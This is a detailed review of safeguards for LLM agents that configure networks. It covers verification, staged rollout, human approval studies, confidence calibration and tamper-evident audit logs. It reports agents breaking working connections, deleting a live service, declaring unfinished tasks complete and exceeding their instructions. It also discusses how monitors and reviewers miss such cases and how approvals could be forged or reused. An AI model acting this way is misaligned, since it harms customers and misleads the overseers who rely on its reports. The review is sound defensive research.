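A digital twin (a copy of the network) that runs router software can reveal faults that a calculation misses. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), the verifier builds the network in containers (isolated environments for running software) and applies the proposed configuration. It then tests whether neighbouring routers connect and whether selected endpoints can reach each other. If a test fails, the agent receives a report and tries again with new constraints. For example, if a connection between two routers is missing, the agent is instructed to define one as the other's neighbour.

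In *Aether* (2026), LLM agents choose the tests. They translate the purpose of a change into a series of calls to verification tools, so if a change is meant to remove one route, they test that the route is gone. This takes less work than testing everything, but an agent that has misunderstood the change may choose tests that confirm its misunderstanding. A fixed set of tests that no agent can skip, such as the comparison of all destinations, would limit this risk.

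Belter and Głąbowski point out in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) that a digital twin predicts what an action would do, but not whether the company should allow it under current conditions. In the hospital example, someone still has to know which traffic matters, even if the prediction is perfect.

### Staged rollout and confirmed commit

In a staged rollout, the NMS installs the filter on one of the three edge routers and measures the effect before installing it on the others. With the /24 filter, traffic to the neighbouring servers would fall sharply at edge-1, and the NMS could stop the rollout. A complaint or a drop in accepted traffic might also reveal that the filter is blocking the hospital. If the hospital sends data only once an hour, a ten-minute trial would probably miss the problem.

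Some changes are dangerous only when part of the network has them. Two routers with old and new routes can briefly send packets back and forth between them, even though both the old and the final configuration are correct. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the safety conditions to hold at every moment of the rollout:

```text
for every t from 0 to T:  I(x_t) = 1
```

Here x_t is the state of the network at time t, T is the end of the rollout, and I is 1 if all the required conditions hold. A simulation of the final configuration tests only x_T.

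Repeating a change can also briefly disrupt a network. Twabi and colleagues give a short OSPF configuration that works the first time it is applied. One line stops all interfaces from looking for neighbouring routers, and the next lets one interface resume. If an agent sends the commands again after a timeout, the router may briefly lose a working connection.

Confirmed commit is a way to undo a change automatically. Enns and colleagues define it as an optional part of NETCONF for devices with a candidate configuration. The NMS might commit the filter with this request:

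```xml
<commit>
  <confirmed/>
  <confirm-timeout>900</confirm-timeout>
</commit>
```

The router applies the change and starts a timer, here 15 minutes. If it doesn't receive a second commit in that time, it restores the earlier configuration. The default timeout is ten minutes. The router also restores the earlier configuration if the session ends before the second commit, unless the client asked for the pending change to outlast the session.

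Automatic rollback works best when a change cuts the NMS off from the router, because the NMS then can't confirm the change. The /24 filter would not break that connection, so a script that confirmed every change after one minute would make a bad filter permanent before the NMS had any measurements. Confirmation should depend on a test of real traffic, and the timeout has to be longer than the interval between measurements. If counters arrive every five minutes, a two-minute timeout would undo both good and bad filters.

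Undoing a change can also remove someone else's work. Enns and colleagues warn that when the router restores the earlier configuration, it may discard changes from other sessions unless the client has locked the router's configuration. During the flood, a lock would protect those changes but stop engineers from editing the router for up to 15 minutes.

### How often LLM-written configurations are wrong

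Lin and colleagues directly compared an agent's performance with and without a YANG schema check. The agent, built on GPT-4o, received 13 requests from network engineers for a data-centre network of four switches. It answered each request three times, which gave 39 configurations, and people judged whether each was correct. If the schema check found an error, the agent could correct its answer.

| Set-up | Correct |
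|---|---|
| Schema check, but no information about the current network | 0% |
| Description of the current network, but no schema check | 33.3% |
| Raw configuration files and schema check | 46.2% |
| Description of the current network and schema check | 76.9% |

The check more than doubled the share of correct configurations, but it didn't help when the agent lacked information about the network's state. The remaining errors were mostly inconsistent addresses, missing settings for some devices, and missing deny rules in traffic filters. A filter without its deny rule can still be valid YANG. The test used only 13 requests, so the percentages are rough.

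Later benchmarks are larger and test whether the network works. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 tasks in emulated networks of several routers. The agents had up to 20 turns to type commands and run diagnostic tests, and they decided when to submit. Hidden tests then checked the result. Each of four models ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 3,840 runs in total. The last two columns below, calculated from the published rates, show how often a run failed even though the agent had submitted it as finished.

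| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Submitted runs that failed, no reasoning | Submitted runs that failed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% | 72% | 83% |
| qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% | 71% | 52% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 65.6% | 79.4% | 23% | 10% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 85.2% | 73.8% | 4% | 20% |

An agent's claim that it has finished is a poor check, especially when it comes from a small model that a network company might run on its own computers. Reasoning made the strongest model perform worse, mainly because the model mishandled the interface. It sometimes issued several actions at once when only one was allowed, received an error, and submitted the task without having configured anything.

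More than half of the DeepSeek agents' actions were diagnostic tests, whereas qwen3-8B put far more of its effort into changing configurations. Partial success was also common. The best agent passed 96.1% of the individual test cases on average but passed every test in only 85.2% of tasks. In a live network, a single unmet requirement could disconnect a customer.

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*. They took real network layouts with 20 to 754 routers, generated working configurations for them and inserted one to eight faults. Nine models received the faulty configurations and a list of what no longer worked, and had to propose a repair in one attempt. The configurations averaged 16,100 lines, of which the faults changed about 50.

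Batfish then calculated how the repaired network would behave. The fix score is the number of problems solved divided by the total number of original and new problems. The regression rate is the number of new problems the repair created, divided by the same total. For example, if ten connections were broken and a model restored eight but broke two others, its fix score would be 8/12, or 67%, and its regression rate 2/12, or 17%.

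| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Completely correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus produced almost the same share of perfect repairs, but GPT-5.2's regression rate was more than twice as high. A company that compared only their fix scores would choose GPT-5.2, even though it broke more. Both models are older than those Shaikh and Montaruli tested for tool poisoning in July 2026, so current models may well do better.

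Protogeros and colleagues conclude that agents should work in a loop with formal verification, which calculates whether a property holds in every case in a model of the network. In their experiment, the models couldn't revise a repair after Batfish had tested it, so the results don't show how many failed repairs such a loop would correct. The schema experiment suggests a large benefit, but for a much simpler kind of error.

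### When another model does the checking

*Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026) tests a loop in which one LLM agent writes the configuration and a second checks it. The loop raised the performance of models without step-by-step reasoning to that of a reasoning model with no checker, but it also introduced some errors.

The models interpreted network layouts much less accurately above 150 to 500 nodes, depending on the model. A checker built on the same kind of model would probably lose accuracy at the same point as the agent it checks. Batfish could still calculate the behaviour of the 754-router network in the repair benchmark. A second model is more useful for questions that software such as Batfish can't answer, such as whether the request itself makes sense.

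### Unsafe steps on the way to a correct result

An agent that restores a connection may have broken another one for a few minutes along the way. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, therefore score safety separately from correctness. A run counts as correct if the network ends in the right state. It counts as safe only if every step satisfies the task's constraints:

```text
safe = 1 if, for every step t from 1 to T, the state s_t satisfies the constraints
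safe = 0 otherwise
```

One study tested five agents on data-centre planning, router faults and access policies for an online shop. The agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old models. Average correctness was 24%, and the best agent stayed below 60%.

Some of the unsafe actions would be serious in a live network. One agent assigned wrong IP addresses and broke working connections. Another deleted a running part of the online shop, which interrupted the service immediately. Other agents were too cautious and often did nothing when a safe repair existed.

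In the online-shop task, two agents had similar scores for correctness and safety after 150 tests. After 2,000 tests, one scored noticeably lower on safety. A company that tests an agent on a few dozen past incidents could easily miss such a difference.

Zhou and colleagues also caution that good results in an emulator don't show that an agent is ready for a live network, where measurements are noisy or missing and systems depend on each other in ways nobody has documented. Twabi and colleagues found that the four agents they tested could solve basic tasks, but on long, expert-level tasks the agents got stuck repeating ineffective commands or destroyed parts of a configuration that were already correct.

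### Limiting the agent to a fixed set of repairs

A company can let the agent choose from a short list of changes instead of checking arbitrary ones. The tool `drop_udp_flood` is a list with one item. Two experiments outside network management show how this works with longer lists.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for responding to security incidents. Its model can request six kinds of action, such as blocking an IP address, stopping a process or disabling a user. The model supplies the address or name, and ordinary software checks the format and inserts it into a prepared command, so the model never writes the command itself.

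The researchers triggered 54 alerts, and the model requested 41 actions. Of these, 36 were correct requests to block the attacker's address. One was a request to stop a process, but the model took the process identifier from the wrong field. The researchers state that the format check would have rejected this request. The other four were requests to block addresses in a scenario that called for disabling a misused account. All 41 actions were waiting for manual approval, so none ran.

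The researchers count the four address blocks as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list, but the intruder could still log in to the account from another address. A format check can't distinguish an attacker's address from a customer's. With `drop_udp_flood`, an agent could choose an approved action and a valid address and still block the hospital.

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, added the option of not acting. Their system can choose from 12 repairs for a test application with 41 connected services, or it can call a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. Before it acts, it estimates how far the effects could spread, how hard the repair would be to reverse, and how uncertain the prediction is. It rejects a repair if any of these estimates exceeds its limit. For example, restarting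 a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects more services and is much harder to undo.

| System | Problems solved | Wrong repairs | Decisions passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM that proposes repairs, with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed procedure for each fault | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Same system without its risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
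| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full system made about half as many wrong repairs as the LLM, but it passed more than a third of its decisions to a person, and the problems that person solved count as successes. The system slightly exceeded the 10% limit the researchers had set for wrong repairs. They trained it on records from a simulated operator, so a real company's incident history might give different results.

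### Authority and evidence in 185 records

Bilal and colleagues asked whether the evidence for safeguards grows with the authority that companies give agents. They screened 2,914 records from 16 kinds of source and kept 185. Of these, 28 test an LLM-based system or component on network or IT operations, 95 study other operational methods, 53 come from other fields, and 9 are standards or official guidance.

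Only 13 of the 28 direct records describe complete operational systems. The survey places them on its ladder of autonomy, which has four levels.

| Level | Tools | Mandatory checks | Systems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | search, retrieval and summaries | sources for every statement, removal of sensitive data, rate limits | 1 |
| Analyst | the above, plus diagnostic queries | links to tool results, stopping rules, handover to a person when uncertain | 7 |
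| Planner with limited write access | the above, plus drafts of changes and a few approved write tools | policy and reachability checks, staged rollout, a plan for undoing the change | 5 |
| Closed loop | continuous reading and writing within a narrow range | strict limits on actions, constant monitoring, automatic undoing, regular audits | 0 |

Most of the read-only systems had been tested in production or on production incidents. Four of the five with limited write access had been tested only in controlled settings. None of the 13 was tested through the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, applying it and undoing it, and none was shown to have an independently assessed way of undoing a change. The evidence is therefore much stronger for an agent that diagnoses the flood than for one that installs and removes filters to stop it.

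The survey can't include systems that companies keep private, and its team did not have two people classify each record independently. Thirteen systems are also too few for reliable percentages. But the team found no tests at all of undoing a change, which is hard to explain as a classification error.

### Are the checks only as good as the written policy?

The hospital example supports the general objection that software can test a change only against rules someone has written and a model of the network someone has built. Bilal and colleagues accept this objection. Even a check that works perfectly guarantees only the properties it covers, and does not rule out outdated data, faults in the checking software or equipment that fails to carry out a command.

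The benchmarks' own tests can also miss faults. Liu and colleagues wrote tests for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly prohibited them, so an agent could pass every test and still break a connection outside the task. Protogeros and colleagues note that verification tools cover only some protocols and can model complex behaviour inaccurately. They used one such tool, Batfish, both to define correct behaviour and to grade the repairs, so an error in Batfish's model could go unnoticed.

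Much of the policy may not have to be written by hand. Protogeros and colleagues extracted an average of 12,700 properties per healthy network, such as which routers can reach which addresses. A company could do the same and treat every existing connection as worth keeping unless someone requests a change to it. This would catch the /24 filter without any rule about the other 255 addresses. But the software would also protect connections that exist by mistake, and might raise an alarm when someone tries to close one.

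A system can also ask the operator about cases that the request leaves open. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) describes a system in which an LLM writes a filter rule and Batfish checks that it matches the specification. The system then shows the operator example packets that would be treated differently by different versions of the change. Suppose `agent-flood` already has an entry that permits UDP traffic from one hospital computer. If the new drop rule goes above that entry, it blocks the computer, and if it goes below, the computer stays connected. Both versions could pass the other checks, so the operator has to choose. Asking the operator helps when the configuration contains some trace of the exception, but not when the exception appears only in a contract.

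A company can also give agents less freedom where its checks are weak. Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score for each change Δ:

```text
Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))
```

Blast is the potential extent of the damage, Novelty is the difference from changes known to be safe, and Coverage is the share of the affected configuration that the tests exercise. The company chooses the weights α, β and γ and the score above which a change can't proceed. Nobody has tested the proposed formula on live changes. The score depends heavily on how the company measures damage. The /24 filter affects one router but 256 addresses, so counting only devices would give it the same score as the correct filter.

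To handle outdated information, Belter and Głąbowski suggest recording the assumptions behind each approved change and watching for events that make them false. For example, the filter for 203.0.113.7 might depend on `agent-flood` being attached to only one interface. When the engineer attached `agent-flood` to a second interface at 13:30, the NMS would rerun the simulation before installing the filter. If the filter were already active, the NMS would have to test the engineer's change against it.

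## Studies of operators who approve changes and of audit records

A filter can pass every automatic check and still cut off a hospital whose traffic is mentioned only in a contract. An operator who knows about the contract can prevent this only if they see the filter in time and examine it carefully.

### The dispute over human approval

Cui and colleagues give people the final say on high-impact changes, while Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues consider it usually impractical to refer every decision to a person. If a company's agents proposed 400 changes a day and a careful review took five minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours a day.

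The two positions overlap. The rule by Cui and colleagues covers only high-impact changes. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues also want people involved, at "quality gates" between the stages of a task, where the agent presents a complete plan, a risk assessment and a specific decision for the person to make. The two groups disagree about which changes need a person's involvement, and whether that person should decide beforehand or watch while the agent works.

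| Arrangement | What happens to the filter for 203.0.113.7 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The NMS holds the filter until an operator decides. | The server stays under attack while the operator is busy, or the operator approves without looking. |
| Supervision during action | The agent installs the filter while an operator watches and can stop it. | The hospital loses its connection until the operator notices. |
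| Approval by risk level | Software decides whether this filter needs an operator. | The software rates a harmful filter as low risk. |

To supervise an agent, operators must be able to interrupt it. Ma and colleagues call for a pause that preserves the agent's state and gives operators time to investigate. According to Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, most current methods can only let an agent run or shut it down, and a shutdown doesn't reliably save the state needed to recover.

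Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, applies more review to riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without approval, and can also edit files inside the project, where the user can review the edits later. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as most shell commands. A network company could similarly let an agent read counters freely, but supervise its use of single-address filters that expire after 15 minutes and require approval for anything wider.

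### How often people approve agents' requests

Some of the largest published figures on approval come from Claude Code. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

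Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. More experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

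Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

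Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify replacing manual approval. The testers also had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live router. The drop during a session is still a warning for network companies, because an agent that requests approval for every small step could tire its reviewers before the important filter comes up for review.

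The automated reviewer makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In a network, an automated reviewer could similarly mistake "stop the flood" for permission to block all traffic to the server. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

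Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how often the developers approved seven types of action without close review, including running privileged commands and changing production settings. Of the respondents, 64% said they often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who reviewed code carefully. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types.

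Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were more careful with four types of action, including privileged commands and production settings. This is a reason to show operators the exact change to a filter, although it doesn't prove that diffs make people careful. The answers are also self-reported, and people may misjudge their own habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully.

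Requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking them, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. An operator reviewing a traffic filter would learn more from a line such as "blocks 256 addresses, one of which is under attack" than from the XML.

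### Would fewer requests lead to better decisions?

The case for approval by risk level depends on people paying more attention when they receive fewer requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the person. People in the third group set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never".

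| | Approval of every action | Model selects requests | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unassigned actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The model flagged all seven unassigned actions for approval, but people still approved 46% of them. Some seemed helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% of this group allowed. But 41% let the assistant read their bank transactions.

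The participants who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unassigned actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. A network company that marks every kind of change as "ask" could likewise find that its operators approved most of the unassigned changes that went ahead. Firm prohibitions, such as a ban on filters wider than /32, don't depend on anyone's attention during an attack.

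Yan's participants risked no real money or data, and Yan added some of the third group after random assignment had ended. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often a network engineer would approve a bad filter. It is stronger evidence against the assumption about attention, because the group with a perfect filter and fewer requests did not do better.

### Errors behind a successful check

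People tend to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

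Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a situation closer to approving a filter that has passed its checks. They gave each of 36 people six programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't find. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the missed cases with a confidence rating, the participant was highly confident that the code was correct. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable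 difference.

A /24 filter that passes the YANG check is a similar hidden error. The results suggest choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the network and giving them enough time. They also suggest that seeing a failed check helps reviewers catch hidden errors only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden errors when the previous task had a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

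### What carries over to network staff

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they work on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks. The other nine mostly tested paid online workers with nothing at stake, or experts on unfamiliar tasks.

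Training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after accounting for differences such as age and trust in AI. The study didn't test network engineers.

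A traffic flood also puts operators under time pressure. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, some earlier experiments found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, and others found that they rely on it less.

There is little direct evidence from network or security operations. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than false output. The study leaves controlled tests of senior and junior analysts to future work. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), 105 network engineers used an LLM assistant while they built and ran a large demonstration network. They rated 68.1% of the evaluated answers positively, but these ratings don't show how often an engineer accepted a wrong answer.

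Approval rates from coding agents are a poor estimate of how often network staff would approve a bad filter. A company could measure its own operators' rate by occasionally inserting a harmful proposal that the NMS will never execute and recording whether the operator rejects it. An attacker may also influence what the operator reads during review.

### Does a score of 90 mean 90%?

In the framework by Cui and colleagues, the confidence score from 0 to 100 drops when telemetry is insufficient. The score is easy to interpret only if it is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the filters with a score of 90 turn out to be correct. A common measure of the discrepancy is the expected calibration error:

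```text
ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|
```

Researchers group answers with similar confidence scores, for example 90 to 100. For each group b, they take the difference between average confidence and accuracy. They then average these differences, weighting each by n_b/N, where n_b is the number of answers in the group and N is the total number of answers. Zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group, and 0.30 means that they differ by an average of 30 percentage points.

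In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a solution to each of 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
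| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 0.5, so the estimates were almost useless for choosing which solutions a person should check.

A rule by Ma and colleagues passes a decision to an operator when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. In the programming test, 72% of the confidence estimates for failed solutions were at least 70%, so with a threshold of 70%, the rule would not have passed most of the failures to an operator.

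Instructing the second agent to look for errors reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the normal reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success for a failed solution, while the error-seeking reviewer found the missing step and estimated 25%. Error-seeking review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for normal review. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so the estimates were no better at distinguishing between them.

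Newer models give mixed results. In question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its predicted success rate averaged 61.7%, but its actual rate was 10.3%.

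In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error ranged from about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A company that switched to a cheaper model could therefore give its operators much less reliable confidence scores, even though their screens looked the same. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for finding evidence, such as web search, made agents overconfident. Access to a retrieval store might have the same effect.

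According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence is useful for ranking but can't be used as a probability until someone recalibrates it. To recalibrate scores for traffic filters, a company would compare past scores with outcomes. If engineers had to correct 40 of 200 filters with scores between 90 and 100, the NMS could display "80% of similar proposals were correct" instead of a score of 95. The company would need new data after each change of model, and a harmful filter would count as correct if the affected customer never complained.

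None of these studies tested network configurations. Until such tests exist, facts that software can establish, such as the age of the telemetry and the number of addresses affected, are a better basis for operators' decisions. It is also uncertain how operators would respond to a well-calibrated score. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) found few experiments on how such signals change security analysts' decisions.

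### Who may approve a change

An approval provides little protection if the agent can submit it. Operators should approve changes through their own login to the NMS, ideally with a physical security key, and the agent should never have access to that session. A message that says "approved" in a shared chat isn't enough, because it doesn't reliably prove who wrote it.

Ma and colleagues expect operators to give many instructions in ordinary language, which software translates into structured commands. An instruction such as "Stop the filter" could mean cancelling a proposed filter or removing an active one, so the NMS should show the operator the translated command before carrying it out.

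Separation of duties means no single person controls every step of a sensitive process. In response to the flood, `operator-12` could start the task and `operator-31` could approve the filter. Neither should be able to change the rules that assign risk levels or delete entries from the audit log. Cui and colleagues leave open when a change should need a second approval.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed 61% of hidden errors. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes, both would miss about 37%. The real figure would probably be higher, because only 8% of participants caught the error on the hardest task, compared with 75% on the easiest, so two people are likely to miss the same difficult errors. A second reviewer may contribute more by checking different evidence, such as customer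 contracts instead of the agent's summary.

Only one operator may be on duty at night. Ma and colleagues recommend an escalation chain, in which the system contacts designated people in turn. The company also needs a rule, made in advance, for when nobody answers, such as allowing a single-address filter for 15 minutes.

### An audit record for the flood

After an incident, an investigator needs to know what the agent read, what it proposed, what the operator saw and what the router did. Suppose `operator-31` defers the proposed filter to check the customer contracts. The hospital turns out to use addresses in the lower half of 198.51.100.0/24, while router measurements show that the flood comes from the upper half. The operator narrows the filter accordingly. The record could look like this, with shortened hashes:

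```json
{
  "task": "flood-118",
  "started_by": "operator-12",
  "agent": "filter-agent-7",
  "model": "model-x, version 3",
  "prompt": "flood-filter, version 14",
  "evidence": [
    {"source": "edge-1 counters", "time": "14:05", "hash": "9c41"},
    {"source": "flood procedure", "version": 8, "hash": "51be"}
  ],
  "tool_results": [
    {"tool": "simulation", "config_from": "14:06", "hash": "e07a"}
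  ],
  "proposed_filter": "drop UDP, 198.51.100.0/24 to 203.0.113.7/32",
  "confidence": 94,
  "risk_level": "high",
  "screen_shown": "b2d8",
  "decisions": [
    {"operator": "operator-31", "time": "14:08", "action": "defer",
     "reason": "check customer contracts"},
    {"operator": "operator-31", "time": "14:13", "action": "modify",
     "approval_id": "A-118"}
  ],
  "final_filter": "drop UDP, 198.51.100.128/25 to 203.0.113.7/32",
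  "checks_on_final_filter": "passed at 14:13",
  "router_answer": {"router": "edge-1", "time": "14:14", "result": "ok"}
}
```

The hashes identify the exact text of each item, which the company keeps in a separate store. `screen_shown` identifies what the operator saw, so an investigator can tell whether the screen included a warning that the operator overlooked. The checks run again on the final filter because operators make mistakes too.

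Cui and colleagues describe most of this information in their text, but the data model in their appendix is much smaller:

| Information | Text | Data model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | required | task identifier only |
| Retrieved documents and their versions | recommended | no field |
| Tool results | recommended | no field |
| Risk level | required | no field |
| Operator's decision | approve, reject, modify or defer | approve, reject or modify |
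| Command that ran | required | generated and modified configuration only |
| Operator's identity | missing from the list of audit fields | included |

Software that followed this model couldn't record the deferral at 14:08. An investigator would see only the later change and might conclude that the operator had ignored the flood for five minutes. Without the version of the procedure, the investigator also couldn't tell whether the agent had read bad advice.

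The YANG model also has room for only one decision, because it defines a single record rather than a list. Every field is optional, so an empty record is valid. The model defines the record as writable configuration, so anyone with write access to that part of the YANG tree could edit it. The confidence field accepts values up to 255, although the example scale ends at 100. These problems would be easy to fix in a later version, since YANG supports lists, mandatory fields, read-only data and value ranges.

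### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who has approved a harmful filter may want to change the record afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own content and the hash of the previous entry:

```text
h_n = H(record_n, h_(n−1))
```

The hash function H produces a practically unique, fixed-length value for each input. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of any later entries.

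*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes such a chain for everything that enters or leaves an agent's working text, memory and tools. The software around the model writes the records, but the log should still include the agent's stated reasons as evidence of what it told the operator. The records also include a count of how often the system has used each approval, since an agent that retries a task might otherwise use one approval several times.

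In the test, writing a record typically took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, and records averaged 524 bytes. A thousand records would take up about half a megabyte, not counting the stored text.

Shah and Kathrotia exclude the case of an operator who can rewrite the whole store. Such an operator could change one entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Deleting the newest entries would also leave a valid, shorter chain. To detect either, the company can regularly send the latest hash to another organisation or a separately managed system.

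Some systems first combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, which joins them in pairs until one remains. The company can then publish that hash and later prove that a record was in the log without revealing the others.

### Tracing with OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording how a request moves through several programs. It represents the whole task as a trace and each step as a span with a start and end time. The trace for the flood might contain these spans:

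```text
flood-118
├─ read counters on edge-1
├─ search flood procedures
├─ model call: draft filter
├─ tool call: simulation
└─ tool call: drop_udp_flood
```

An engineer can quickly see which step was slow or failed. But Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues point out that OpenTelemetry has no standard way to mark a step as high risk, suspended and awaiting human approval. In the example, the six minutes between the simulation and the final tool call would appear as an unexplained gap. A company can define its own label for such a step, but another supplier's monitoring software may not recognize it.

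Shah and Kathrotia compared their records with OpenTelemetry traces and a log of tool calls in 240 test runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. The traces led to the exact step that caused the fault in 10.8% of the faulty runs, the log in 16.7%, and the full records in 98.3%. Without the links between each output and its inputs, the records led to that step in only 48.3%. They chose the six kinds of fault themselves and designed the records to reveal such faults, so the records may work less well on real incidents.

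A company can have both by sending the fuller records as spans through an existing tracing system. The NMS can add the approval identifier to the span for `drop_udp_flood`, so an engineer can go from the trace to the operator's decision.

### Secrets in logs

A complete log would be valuable to an attacker, since it could contain access tokens, router configurations and customer details. Cui and colleagues note that audit records must protect such data. Software should remove tokens and passwords before it writes an entry. An investigator needs to know which token the agent used, but an identifier is enough for that.

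Hashing doesn't always hide a value. An attacker could hash all of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, because an attacker can't calculate them without the secret key. They would keep the full text that reviewers need, such as tool arguments, in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

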